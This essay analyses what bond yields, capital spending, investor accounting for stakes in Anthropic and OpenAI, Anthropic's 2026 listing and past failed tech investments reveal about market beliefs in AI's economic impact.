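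For the releases that made forecasters expect faster progress, the falls are therefore hard to explain as chance. A stricter test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the bond data in time, gives p-values for those releases of 0.030 over the shorter period and 0.120 over the longer one. The results stayed similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release, or compared the releases with dates such as central bank meetings and inflation reports.

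The overlap between release windows is a serious weakness. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, and each has a window of up to 61 trading days in a year with about 250, so an average day in 2025 falls in about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for this, but they acknowledge that the adjustment works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

The result is also the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts, since yields should rise if good news about AI makes people expect faster growth. Under the simplest model, the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi call these figures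 surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

Maresca's model offers one explanation, since good news for shareholders can be bad news for the people who price bonds. Another is that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI shares and put some of those savings into bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue for a third. Faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so its bonds would become safer and their yields would fall. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates. But the cost of insuring against a US default didn't move much around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

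Daniel Björkegren applied a similar method in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That suggests traders care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

The study is reasonable evidence that bond traders think AI matters for the whole economy. It can't show whether they expect AI to make people richer, because the data fit competing explanations that differ on this point.

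### When spending and market prices disagree

Record capital expenditure and low real yields conflict less than they seem to as evidence of confidence in AI. The spending seems to imply great confidence and the yields very little, but the spending requires much less than explosive growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and about half a point even in the "singularity" scenario, if investors are fairly averse to risk. Uncertainty about AI makes people save more, which offsets much of the effect of faster growth on the rate. Managers who expect a very large AI industry and bond traders who expect a fairly normal economy could therefore both be right.

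The two groups also forecast different things. Amazon's managers need to know whether customers will rent its chips over the next five or six years, and they can see orders that bond traders can't. Someone who buys a 30-year bond cares about inflation and the whole economy until the 2050s. Low yields are therefore almost no evidence against Amazon's forecast of cloud demand.

Bond prices are more relevant to the claim that technology companies expect AGI to transform the economy soon. If managers do believe this, most bond traders apparently don't share their confidence. Neither group is an ideal judge. Managers know more about the technology, but they are spending shareholders' money and usually benefit from running a bigger company. Traders lose money when they are wrong, but they may know little about AI, and they couldn't profit from correctly betting that humanity will die out.

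Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that AI will bring economic growth of 30% a year within 20 years. The reader thinks capital expenditure this high is 1.5 times as likely if that is true as if it is false, and yields this low are half as likely. Together, the evidence reduces the belief to about 16%. In this invented example, the change is small because heavy spending has many explanations besides AGI, and low yields are compatible with a real chance of it.

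## Judging the reading by later gains and losses

In the quarter from July to September 2025, Amazon reported a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, while OpenAI's losses cut Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion. Yet investors had recently raised their valuations of both labs. Most of the difference in reported results came from accounting rules, so those results don't show that Amazon chose a better investment than Microsoft.

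### How a stake enters the accounts

A paper gain is a rise in the recorded value of a stake that the owner hasn't sold. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so Amazon records them at the price of the latest comparable share sale, and any change in that price goes into its profit. If nobody buys shares for six months, the recorded value usually stays the same, however well or badly the lab is doing.

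Amazon revalues its Anthropic convertible notes every quarter but keeps the gains out of its profit until it exchanges the notes for shares. At the end of March 2026, it had $36.3 billion of these unrealised gains, more than half of its total paper gain on Anthropic.

Microsoft uses the equity method for its OpenAI stake, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses. A higher price in a funding round doesn't directly add to Microsoft's profit.

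Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, nearly three times its valuation in March. Amazon had to record a gain because companies must update the value of such stakes when the price per share changes, as NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* explains. Alphabet's profit that quarter included $10.7 billion of gains on shares, partly from Anthropic. OpenAI's investors were also paying more for its shares, but Microsoft had to report part of OpenAI's growing loss. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, telling an analyst that OpenAI's losses explained the whole increase in the loss Microsoft reported.

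Swapping the two companies' accounting methods would have turned Microsoft's reported losses into gains and Amazon's gains into losses. Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion that October, so Amazon's method would have given it a total paper gain of more than $120 billion. Under Microsoft's method, Amazon would have recorded 14.6% of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion. It instead reported about $70 billion of gains, mainly from Anthropic.

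Outsiders also use Microsoft's figure to make rough estimates of OpenAI's losses. Dividing $3.1 billion by 27% gives the $11.5 billion quarterly loss in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025). But the $3.1 billion is after tax, and the pre-tax figure of about $4.1 billion would imply a loss of about $15 billion. Microsoft's share of the losses may also have differed from 27% before OpenAI's restructuring in October.

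The equity method can still produce a gain when other investors buy in. Suppose a company owns 30% of a lab with $10 billion of net assets, so its share is $3 billion. New investors add $20 billion, and the company's holding falls to 25% of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion. It reports a $4.5 billion "dilution gain" without having sold anything. OpenAI's restructuring gave Microsoft a one-time gain of this kind, which GeekWire put at $7.6 billion after tax.

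| Period | Company | Effect on profit | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Amazon | +$9.5bn | Anthropic's funding round at $183bn |
| July–September 2025 | Microsoft | −$3.1bn | Its share of OpenAI's losses |
| October–December 2025 | Microsoft | +$7.6bn | OpenAI's restructuring |
| January–March 2026 | Amazon | +$16.8bn | Anthropic's round at $380bn, and exchanging notes for shares |
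| April–June 2026 | Amazon | +$53.4bn | Mainly Anthropic, which raised money at $965bn |
| July–September 2026 | Microsoft | +$0.2bn | Gains and losses on OpenAI that almost cancelled out |

Amazon's figures are before tax and Microsoft's are after tax, so they aren't directly comparable.

These gains can dominate a company's results. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, compared with operating income of $27.5 billion. In the third quarter, its operating income rose to $28.1 billion from $17.4 billion a year earlier, but its net income fell slightly because the 2025 gain on Anthropic did not recur. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% that quarter. Amazon's reported gains therefore follow the timing of Anthropic's share sales much more closely than the performance of Anthropic's business.

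Microsoft's results changed in the same way. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) shows that net income for the quarter to September 2026 grew by 32%, but would have grown by 18% without OpenAI. Most of the difference arose because the comparison quarter included a $3.1 billion loss.

The same increase in a lab's value can appear as a gain for the investor and a loss for the lab. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Most of the remaining $80 billion of its loss came from the effect of its rising valuation on its convertible notes and similar contracts. thezvi puts this adjustment at $72 billion and says Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive.

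### Anthropic's listing

Before November 2026, the value of these stakes depended on occasional private sales. Anthropic and its founders then sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, above their target range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

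The shares fell below the offer price within four trading days and reached a low of $73.85, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). By 4 December they had recovered to $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. The table uses those prices to value the 1.94 billion shares Amazon held at the listing, Google's 1.77 billion, and the shares sold privately to the seven companies. Google's total includes some of those privately sold shares.

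| | Share price | Amazon's shares | Google's shares | Shares sold privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $161bn | $147bn | $26.0bn |
| First trade | $111.50 | $216bn | $197bn | $34.9bn |
| First close | $97.17 | $189bn | $172bn | $30.4bn |
| Lowest price | $73.85 | $143bn | $131bn | $23.1bn |
| 4 December | $126.00 | $244bn | $223bn | $39.5bn |

Lichtenberg calculated that Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the offer price, after subtracting the $51 billion they had invested. That understates the gain, because the calculation subtracts the cost of notes that Amazon still holds but leaves out their value. Adding about $128 billion for the notes brings the gain to about $385 billion.

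Headlines also gave several valuations for Anthropic at almost the same time. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive. Multiplying an investor's percentage of existing shares by the $1.5 trillion figure would overstate the value of the stake by more than a third.

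Amazon and Google would probably get less than the recorded value if they sold their stakes. Amazon would have to sell about twice as many shares as the public bought in the largest listing in history, which would probably push the price down. It also can't sell some of its shares for months. The recorded value is a fair estimate of what a few more shares would sell for today, but a much less reliable estimate of the cash Amazon could raise from its whole stake.

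### What the price shows about belief

Anthropic's share price is evidence of what some buyers think the company is worth now, but not of what all investors think, because the public bought only about 7% of its shares at the listing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds buy a company's shares because it is in the index, whatever their managers think of it.

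Even analysts who study the company disagree about its value. In late November, their target prices for Anthropic included $90 from HSBC and $300 from Arete Research. Opinions can also change quickly. The Paypers (2026) reported that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but by early November some were considering $1.1 trillion. A company briefing and a fall in technology shares each accounted for part of the change.

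The seven companies that bought the $26 billion of shares include Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. As suppliers, they might have bought partly to protect a customer, but their purchases probably weren't needed to support the $83 price. BlackRock got only about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it requested, according to people cited by Hindustan Times, and some other institutions got none. Investors sometimes ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of their request, so those requests may overstate demand.

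The price is much weaker evidence of what Amazon believed when it first lent Anthropic money in 2023. Amazon's shares gained about $101 billion in value between the low in November and 4 December, but nothing in those days could have changed what its executives thought three years earlier.

A later success can be evidence of earlier confidence if the investor usually forecasts well. Suppose a reader thinks Amazon gave Anthropic either a 10% or a 50% chance of success in 2023, and considers both equally likely. If Amazon's forecasts are accurate, success was five times as likely in the second case, so after a success the reader should put the chance that Amazon was confident at 83%. If Amazon was only guessing, the success is no evidence of its confidence, and the reader should stay at 50%.

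Anthropic's later gains are not evidence of what its investors expected if the reader picked the company because it had succeeded and would otherwise have picked another successful lab. The example was then certain to be a success, whatever the investors had believed. Most discussions of these stakes choose their examples this way, because people write more about Amazon and Anthropic than about investments that came to nothing.

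Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the earlier odds. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible endings. People who were told that a particular ending had happened thought it had been more likely than people who weren't told did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who knows Anthropic's share price will probably find it hard to imagine how risky the first loan looked.

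### Investments that failed

Large companies have also lost billions on technologies that they had studied closely.

| Investor and company | What happened | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ford in Argo AI | Argo, which developed self-driving cars, closed in October 2022 | $2.7bn written off |
| Volkswagen in Argo AI | Same closure | About €1.9bn written off |
| General Motors in Cruise | GM stopped funding its driverless taxi business in December 2024 | More than $10bn spent |
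| Microsoft in Cruise | Same decision by GM | About $0.8bn written off |
| SoftBank in WeWork | WeWork, which rents out shared offices, went bankrupt in November 2023 | About $11.5bn on shares, according to press reports |

Ford recorded a $3.5 billion gain on Argo in 2020, when Volkswagen bought into the company at a valuation of more than $7 billion. Two years later Ford wrote off its stake, saying that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. The earlier gain was therefore poor evidence that Ford had judged driverless cars correctly. The price Volkswagen paid was also a poor guide to what Argo would become, even though Volkswagen was a well-informed buyer with its own engineers.

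Cruise, a driverless taxi company, was worth about $30 billion when Microsoft invested in January 2021. SoftBank, which had put in at least $900 million, sold its stake to General Motors for $2.1 billion the next year. SoftBank made money because it sold before Cruise failed, so its profit doesn't show that driverless taxis were a good business. SoftBank's loss on WeWork also doesn't show that it had doubted the company, which was valued at $47 billion in January 2019 largely because SoftBank was willing to pay that price.

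Amazon has lost a large paper gain before. It owned part of Rivian, an electric vehicle maker that supplies its delivery vans. Rivian listed in November 2021 at $78 a share and rose 29% on its first day, more than Anthropic did. Amazon recorded an $11.8 billion gain on the stake that quarter. During 2022 Rivian's shares fell by more than 80%, and Amazon recorded a loss of $12.7 billion. The remaining stake, about $2.9 billion, was still worth more than Amazon had paid. But judging Amazon's foresight by the stake's value would have given very different answers at the end of 2021 and a year later.

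The losses in the table don't show that corporate investments usually fail. They total about $27 billion, roughly a tenth of Amazon and Google's paper gain on Anthropic at the offer price. An investor in all of these companies and Anthropic could be far ahead. A company could therefore make a large gain on a deal it had little confidence in beforehand.

### A fair test

For a fairer test, an analyst would record the terms of each deal before anyone knows the result: the money at risk, the payoff that would count as success, the deadline and the break-even probability. The payoff has to be one the investor could have had in mind at the time. The very low break-even probabilities for Amazon's early notes don't meet this requirement because they are calculated from the $83 listing price. Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI meet it because the contracts capped the payoff in advance.

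The analyst then needs a rule for choosing deals that doesn't depend on how they turned out. One option is to include every investment of at least $100 million that a large technology or car company made in an AI company between 2016 and 2024. The list would include Argo and Cruise, and smaller labs such as Inflection, whose investors had valued it at several times what Microsoft later paid. It should also include deals that ended quietly, which are the easiest to miss because companies rarely announce small write-offs.

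Finally, the analyst compares the number of successes with the number the prices required. Suppose the list has 20 similar deals with an average break-even probability of 15%, so investors needed about three successes to break even. If ten succeeded, the investors paid well below what the deals were worth, and might have known it. If three succeeded, the results give no reason to think the investors were more confident than the prices implied.

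Results in between are hard to interpret because of luck. If each deal had a 15% chance of success, five or more of the 20 would succeed about one time in six. The true uncertainty is larger, because the deals aren't independent. Argo and Cruise both struggled because driverless cars were harder to build than their owners had hoped, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gained from the same rise in demand for AI. Twenty AI investments from the same few years may provide little more evidence than four or five unrelated ones.

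Counting successes also ignores their size, so the analyst should compare the total investors paid with the total they got back. For AI labs, the result would depend almost entirely on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the gains on both are still unrealized.

A reader can start such a record now for the companies that bought Anthropic shares at $83. If they want 15% a year for five years, the shares would have to be worth about $167 on average in November 2031. If success means $300 a share, the highest of the analysts' targets above, and failure means nothing, the break-even probability is 56%. For someone who bought at $126 on 4 December, it is 84%. Both percentages are too high because the calculation leaves out every outcome between zero and $300, but it shows that buying after a large gain takes more confidence in the same outcome.
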